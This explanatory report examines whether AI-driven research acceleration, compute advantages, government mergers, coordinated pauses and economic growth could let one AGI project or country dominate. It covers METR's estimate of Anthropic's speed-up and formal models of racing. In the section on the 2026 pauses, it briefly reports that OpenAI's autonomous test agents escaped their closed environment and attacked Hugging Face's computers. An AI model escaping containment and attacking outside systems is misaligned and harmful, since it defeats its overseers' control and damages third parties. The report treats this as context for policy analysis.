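The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

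Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

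The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence. Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

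Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. Users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how its questions were framed.

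If the twelvefold figure were right, it would allow a rough estimate of σ. Getting twice the research output from twelve times the labour implies a σ of about 0.55 and a ceiling of 2.3 times the original output. But if half of normal progress comes from extra training compute, and that half has not sped up, research output must have tripled for total progress to double. This implies a σ of about 0.84 and a ceiling of 40 times the original output. The same evidence could therefore mean that the acceleration is nearly over or that most of it is still to come.

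METR saw no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

### Is the loop sustaining itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting a runaway loop, because such a loop requires r to stay above 1. Before METR's report came out, the futurist and science-fiction writer Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

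In a METR note (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say the greatest uncertainty is how much the improvement of algorithms speeds up as models get better. They could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration, and they call their numbers a first draft.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold is met when two years of normal progress happen in one year, AI causes a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend seems likely to continue. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

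Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that its current models had met the threshold. Waiting for proof would have meant acting late, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. But the company hasn't published the forecasts, so outsiders can't check them.

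### Why the leader might gain more than the second

With the same chips and methods, a follower that starts using AI to do AI research six weeks after the leader stays six weeks behind. The delay grows only if the leader has a further advantage, such as more compute or methods that the follower cannot copy.

The earlier example can show how much each of these matters. Suppose again that the leader's first doubling of total research takes six months. Its algorithms become 16 times as efficient after about 17 months if r is 1.2, or after 40 months if r is 0.8. The table shows how many times as efficient as the follower's they are at that point:

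| Follower | Leader's advantage, r = 1.2 | Leader's advantage, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same compute but starts six weeks later | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Has two-thirds of the compute and starts at the same time | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |
| Has a quarter of the compute and starts at the same time | 8.9 times | 6.6 times |
| Copies all the leader's methods after three months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

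The first three rows assume that nothing leaks, and the last row assumes that the follower adds nothing of its own. Compute matters much more than a head start of a few weeks, at least early on. If r stayed above 1 until each round took only days, a six-week head start would become a very large lead.

Compute matters so much because it runs both the experiments and the AI researchers. A laboratory with few chips can now partly compensate by hiring brilliant people, but once AI does most of the research, the laboratory with more chips also has more researchers. If experiments are the main constraint, as the compute-bottleneck objection holds, a better model helps its owner less, but extra chips still help a great deal.

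The developer with the best model may not have the most chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably both used more compute than Anthropic. If Anthropic entered the loop first, its rivals' extra chips could help them overtake it. A Chinese developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would be in a much worse position and depend heavily on copying. So the loop is more likely to separate the three best-equipped American developers from everyone else than to separate one of them from the other two.

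### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all better than any it had offered to the public. Employees said its best internal model raised their productivity by about twice as much as they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those reports are even roughly right, a few months' lead in internal models could speed up research considerably.

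Outsiders who see only the public models could also underestimate the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that those models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by normal progress. The acceleration is much harder to dismiss when the recent internal models are included.

But rivals also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can compare them. Keeping a model in-house also means giving up sales. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that laboratories have strong incentives to spread their systems throughout the economy, and that this slows the more explosive versions of the loop.

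Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A company can keep using a model for its own research while withholding it from customers. If Amodei is right, rivals still caught up considerably during those four months, so using AI for AI research was not yet enough to preserve the lead. The effect may have grown since, as most of the measured gains from internal models came later.

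### What rivals can learn about the loop

Anthropic evidently believes it knows things about automating research that others do not. It told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

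The redactions can protect details, but rivals now know that an outside group with unusual access found that the pace had doubled, mostly because AI was assisting people rather than working alone. They can look for the same gains. Departing employees may also take the details with them, or someone may steal them, and a model that Anthropic sells can help other companies write code and run experiments. A new algorithm that works on ordinary chips would be especially easy to adopt, while a system for coordinating thousands of agents, built around one company's code and data, would probably take longer to copy.

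So far there is little sign that the loop has helped Anthropic pull ahead of the other leading developers. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked unusually slow, in which case some of its recent speed-up would be catching up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that the comparison understates its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that Anthropic had sped up. Even so, Anthropic would not gain on rivals that had sped up as much, and no outside group has yet made a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

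## How governments, mergers and pauses could leave one project

An AGI project could also become the only one without outpacing the others. A government might merge the leading developers, or one company might buy its failing rivals. Chipmakers might reserve their best chips for one customer, or the law might set conditions that hardly any developer can meet.

### A government takeover

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Two years later, the leading American developers are still separate companies.

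In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He didn't think this required formal nationalisation. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government.

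Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could protect its models from an all-out Chinese spying effort. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. Aschenbrenner also wanted an elected government, rather than a chief executive, to control a technology with such military power. He thought a merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety, whereas competing companies would find it hard to slow down.

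In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but rejected his conclusion. He pointed out that armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, which governments mostly buy from private industry. To protect the secrets of a bomber, a government has to control the blueprints and the last few steps of production, but not the power stations. The same approach could work for AI if it is a general input that armies combine with secret data and equipment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that AI, unlike electricity, has a choke point, because training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips, which a state can monitor and control much as it can uranium enrichment.

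The commenter is probably right about the choke point, but a government can control it through export rules, contracts or licences without merging any companies. Nationalisation would also be very expensive, since investors valued Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities to change minds in Washington. At least one candidate came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. The government responded with a voluntary agreement, which is weak evidence against his forecast, though the forecast still has two years to run.

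### How large a pooled project could be

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much compute a national project could use by the end of 2027. They assumed it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the economy as the American space programme at its peak and twice that of the Manhattan Project. Hardware would take 80 percent of the money, and each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. If all the chips then worked on one training run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

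A second calculation, based on the chips Nvidia was likely to sell in the United States, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used to train the largest model in mid-2025. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add enough gas-fired capacity in 2027 to supply that, and the government could order suppliers to serve the project first.

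The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and it ignores how such a large order would affect chip prices. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. Very large training runs also need smaller trial runs first, which take time regardless of funding.

Private spending has since exceeded the budget assumed for a government project, so such a project would get ahead mainly by combining what the companies already have. Berg and Ho thought consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

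The gain looks smaller in more recent figures. In December 2025, the five American developers for which Epoch AI has estimates together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate lags, that advantage amounts to about six months.

A badly managed merger could easily waste six months. Researchers from five companies would have to agree on tools, training methods and a chain of command, and some would leave. Today, a company that makes poor choices loses ground to a better-run rival. A single project would have no domestic rival to expose its mistakes, and would probably be less well run than the best of five independent companies.

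### An allied project with first call on chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which one company leads the work and several allied governments share the cost. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

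The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one frontier model on them. If that went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster with each new generation. Remaining private and national projects would then join. China would stay outside because of the risk of spying, but the partnership could offer it inspections and other evidence that no secret training was under way.

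Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership for a fixed period. Once the partnership had trained its model, it could sell the chips to licensed companies. The proposal would not ban companies from training frontier models, but he thinks it could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one.

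This would take time to work, because rivals would keep the chips they already own. But if they always had to wait for the next generation of chips, they would stay behind while the arrangement lasted. The plan also depends on compute continuing to determine who leads. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or methods for training across scattered data centres, would weaken the case for the plan.

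Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, using his own judgement. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The American government would probably make the final decisions, but the allies would have some leverage because they make the machines and chips that the project needs. The partnership is still a proposal, and he expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, which would be too late if AGI arrives within a few years.

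### Takeovers and licences

Mergers could also shrink the field one company at a time. American law can block mergers that greatly reduce competition, but a buyer may be able to defend one by showing that the target would otherwise fail and has no more suitable buyer. Google and Amazon would be obvious candidates to rescue Anthropic, since they already own part of it. Any buyer would have to deal with Anthropic's enormous compute contracts.

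*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the British research organisation Forethought, argues that rising costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. That threshold is probably too low, since price competition raises it to four times the training cost in Sutton's simplest case.

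Licences could keep new companies from replacing those that drop out. Belfield suggests that developers might eventually need a regulator's approval before any training run that uses more than a certain amount of compute, and that governments could deny large numbers of chips to companies that refuse oversight. He expects the burden to be light, since only a few rich companies do training runs that large.

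David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls a similar set of rules "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies shape the law to suit themselves. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small, specialised models can't. If compliance cost $200 million a year, it would add about 0.4 percent to Anthropic's costs but could exceed a start-up's entire budget. If the rules applied only above a high compute threshold, the start-up would be exempt until it tried to reach the frontier.

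Like other entry barriers, a licence would produce a single winner only if its requirements were so strict that only one project could meet them. One such requirement is security against the most capable foreign spies, which Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to achieve unless the government requires it and helps them.

### Would one Western project be a good idea?

Forethought's analysis concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI development into one project is "probably net bad". A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could restrain the companies without a merger, and competition has some benefits for safety. Rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

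The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligence. But China might respond by merging its own developers, stealing more secrets or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China could also find it politically difficult to stop.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government security experts. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought expects that fewer groups would be able to steal the project's model, but China might still succeed because it would have the strongest motive and great resources.

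The paper's main concern is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor able to expose its abuses and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the president, making it easier for a small group to seize political power. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but according to the paper, these would probably not hold once the project became extremely powerful.

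The authors say they would reconsider if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain several projects. Their view also depends partly on their estimate that the risk of disaster from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

Forethought also suggests ways to keep a leader within reach of its rivals. One is to make the leader sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. At the growth rates used earlier, a tenfold advantage in effective compute is a lead of about ten months, so rivals with enough chips to run the models would never be much further behind than that.

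### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 autonomous AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's computers. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. The interruption was short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September.

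On 12 September Amodei called on developers to slow down enough for safety research to keep up. As a first step, he proposed letting outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The accord is voluntary, with no deadlines or penalties. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the frontier developers already had these arrangements, so putting the accord into law would require few changes from them while burdening newcomers.

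Amodei went further on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work. It continued smaller experiments, which would make up for some of the delay (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

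In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, separately proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit.

Congress had enacted none of these ideas by early December, which weakens Forethought's hope that regulation could restrain a race between separate companies. Some competitors also kept releasing models. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals.

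### What a pause does to a lead

The effect of a pause depends on who has to stop and when. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its closest follower:

| Kind of pause | Follower's lag afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the leader stops, for six weeks | 1.5 months |
| Both stop for the same six weeks | 3 months |
| The leader waits at a capability limit for six months | None, because the follower catches up |
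| Both wait 75 days after finishing each model | 3 months |

As the last case shows, a slowdown shared by all developers can reduce the leader's advantage in capability without changing its lead in time. If developers previously produced a new generation of models every three months, the follower's three-month lag put it one generation behind. With a wait of 75 days, each generation takes about five and a half months, so the same lag is only a little over half a generation.

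Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also forbids its staff to use it for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. If Congress applied its longer waiting period only to such models, the leader would lose up to three months with every generation, while a close follower might not have to wait at all.

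During a pause in training, employees can still change jobs and spies can still steal secrets, so a follower may catch up. But new data centres also keep opening, and a company with a lot of chips on order could come out of a long pause with a larger compute advantage than it had before.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at six to twelve months, so waiting 90 days after each model could erase that lead within two to four generations. He wants tighter chip controls to protect it. The loss would probably be smaller, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg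 Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, which would mean no winner if other countries did the same.

### A model of racing and slowing down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers would go with and without a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout the period. Safety research gets 5 percent of the compute, and the rest goes to serving customers.

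A developer that speeds up earns its rewards sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. It also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business. Because the others bear part of this risk, each developer goes faster than would be best for the group. Gan calculates how much a month's delay has to reduce the total danger before a developer will accept it:

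required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r, the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards, is 0.25 percent. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the required reduction is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, nobody can get ahead and the group takes all of the danger into account, so the required reduction is only r, or 0.25 percent a month.

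| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If N is 1, the formula also reduces to r. A single project would therefore move as slowly as three developers under a common rule, which seems a strong argument for merging them. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, and a merged American project might still race against China. Developers in the model would also choose the slower pace without merging if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead.

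The common rule nearly stops capability research by giving it almost no compute, and the takeoff finishes only because the total compute supply doubles every six months. A milder rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year would make it last 30 months and reduce the risk to 47 percent.

A developer that adopts the common rule alone achieves much less. Its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. Restraint also reduces a developer's chance of winning, though not by much if the delay is short. With three equal developers, a six-week delay lowers that chance from 33 to about 31 percent. The White House Accord would not slow the race in this model, because it doesn't change what developers gain from speed, but its audits might lead them to do more safety research. If safety received 25 percent of compute, the risk would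 fall to 54 percent, even though developers would race faster.

The figures of 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions. Gan took them from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the developers race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though they didn't ask about this exact scenario. The model also starts with equal developers, so it can't show whether a common rule would preserve an existing lead.

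### Slowing down together and antitrust law

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight's guide warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, can forbid. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of making an illegal agreement of this kind, possibly harming paying subscribers.

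By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

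Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. One possible model is a 2014 policy that reassured companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy may not cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection was still under debate in mid-November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

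Antitrust law makes it harder for the leading developers to merge, which helps keep several projects running. It also makes it riskier for them to slow down together, whereas a merged company could slow down without needing an agreement with a rival. A law that set the same pace for every developer would avoid this risk, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

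## How a lead in AI could become control over others

An actor that gets far ahead in AI at first has only a better AI system. Amodei has written that if Chinese projects took the lead, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones. Somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the finished drones to the battlefield.

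Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but he wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to explain what China could do with it. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories. A lead would matter if, for instance, China's AI could break into American weapons systems and American AI couldn't detect the attack or repair the damage. The advantage would also have to last after the next American model came out.

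### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader might come to dominate by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The others start with three times the leader's output, and each year the leader gains on them by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or 1.262. It therefore passes half of world output after ln 3 / ln 1.262 = 4.7 years. The result depends heavily on how fast the others grow:

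| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 30% | 15% | 9.0 | 27 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |
| 20% | 3% | 7.2 | 22 |

No large economy has sustained annual growth close to 30 percent. China's highest annual growth since its reforms began in 1978 was about 15 percent. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He thinks it could, because he has in mind AI that also does physical work through robots. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and so on.

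In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. If one country starts twice as large as another, it might grow by 4 percent a year at first while the smaller one grows by 2 percent. The larger country is six times the size of the other after 20 years and 26 times its size after 24. A year later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so the model can describe only a limited period.

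Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States had a quarter of world output and tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader must first pass half of world output. He thinks AI could take the United States that far, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

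The leader would also need things that only other countries make, such as ASML's machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. At 30 percent growth a year, recovery would take more than four years, which may be longer than voters would accept. Davidson thinks the leader might instead withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

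Energy and factories could hold growth back even if trade continued. In the 4.7-year example, the leader's output grows to about three and a half times its starting level. If electricity use kept pace, the country would have to add two and a half times its existing supply in under five years. American electricity use barely grew between the mid-2000s and 2020. Some of the extra output could come from better designs and services, which need less power, but robots and data centres need a lot.

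Davidson thinks copying is the most serious objection. AGI would provide an enormous amount of thinking, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, who would use them to build better robots in Germany. Anyone who bought a robot could take it apart to copy it. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen in other countries, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

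A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be easier to keep once AI does the research, because no employees would know them and no human spy could get a job in the laboratory. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good point about research methods, but it doesn't apply to products the leader sells abroad, and a leader that sold nothing would have trouble paying for such growth.

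The same argument is harder to make for a single company, though Davidson still calls it "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings). Its government would also have to let this happen. The rest of the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, overtaking would take more than eight years. He has since become less sceptical, because a company in this position might have AI well beyond AGI.

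A leader that outgrew the others could still lose its advantage once it reached the limits of technology and they caught up. Davidson suggests it could make the advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled 90 percent of the rest would be very hard to overtake. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of the resources in space, especially if the others anticipated the attempt.

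### Refusing to sell

A leader could slow copying by refusing to sell its AI abroad. Suppose that with open trade the leader grows by 30 percent a year and everyone else by 15 percent, while a ban on foreign sales reduces these rates to 20 and 3 percent. With the ban, the leader passes half of world output after 7.2 years instead of 9. But its economy at that point is only a little over half as large as it would have been with open trade, so the policy makes sense only for a government that cares more about its rank than its wealth.

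The United States has accepted a cost of this kind with its controls on chip exports to China. A ban on AI services would hurt American developers much more, because they would lose foreign revenue and Chinese competitors might take their foreign customers. Davidson thinks a ban would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would exclude authoritarian countries, or that a small group would impose a ban after seizing power.

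Experience with chips suggests that denying rivals key resources works only partly. Chinese companies own only a small share of the leading AI chips, yet their best models were less than a year behind in 2026. A chip shortage might hurt more once AI does most of the research. But export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and they work only with the help of the Netherlands, Taiwan and a few others.

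A company has weaker tools. Davidson mentions buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for rules that favour the leader, and sabotaging rivals. But no developer has nearly enough money to buy that much compute, and sabotage would be a crime. A leading company would have more power over countries that depend on its models. Segal warns that such companies could set technical and safety standards before governments regulate them. A country with no frontier developer of its own might have to accept those standards long before anyone threatened it with force.

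### Defeating a nuclear-armed rival

Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that whoever leads on superintelligence "will have a decisive military advantage". Jim Mitre, who directs research on global risks at RAND, was more cautious. According to The Washington Times (2025), he told senators in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the enemy couldn't respond with its own. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he asks what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers.

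An enemy that could no longer carry out cyberattacks would still have its nuclear missiles. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib describe how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided all-out war because each expected the other to survive an attack long enough to destroy it in return. To dominate a nuclear power by force, the leader in AI would have to destroy or disable nearly all of that country's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them in flight.

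In a paper in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make either possible. A calculation supports him. China had about 600 warheads in 2025. If an attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, six would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about 0.2 percent. For even odds of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of almost 99.9 percent per warhead.

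This assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. A flaw in the command system could disable hundreds of missiles together, so a cyberattack might succeed where bombs would not. But Fearon points out that the attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions. If it failed, the attacker could lose its own cities. The defender could also disconnect its systems from outside networks, use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep other ways of delivering them.

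AI might make missiles and submarines easier to find by searching satellite pictures and other sensor data. However, an article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, argues that AI could help those hiding weapons at least as much as those looking for them. For example, a defender could use it to plan convincing decoys.

Fearon's argument applies only to countries with a well-prepared nuclear force, and it is strongest when the two sides are of similar size. A country with 99 percent of world output could afford hundreds of interceptors for every enemy missile and would have years to look for weaknesses. Even so, North Korea's small nuclear arsenal makes other countries very reluctant to invade, although its economy is one of the world's poorest. A leader could have an economy a hundred times larger than a nuclear power's and still be unable to control that country.

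The leader might still defeat countries without nuclear weapons, or win a limited war that stayed conventional. MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* describes a RAND report on how AI could change such wars. One of the report's main findings, according to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, is that a large swarm of cheap drones beats a smaller number of better ones. Lanchester's square law, the best-known model of how numbers weigh against quality, dates from the First World War and measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs drones nine times as effective to fight on equal terms. That favours China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones,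 even if American models are somewhat better.

Producing weapons also takes time. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Simple drones are much quicker to make. Ukraine produced thousands in 2022 and more than a million in 2024.

Long production times don't necessarily cancel a lead. Suppose the leader's AI designs a new weapon six months before the rival's AI does, and both countries then need two years to start mass production. The leader would have a six-month monopoly, but only with as many weapons as its factories could make in that time. That number may be small, as it was for the United States, which had about nine atomic bombs a year after its first test. If the rival needed only eighteen months to start production, the leader would have no head start.

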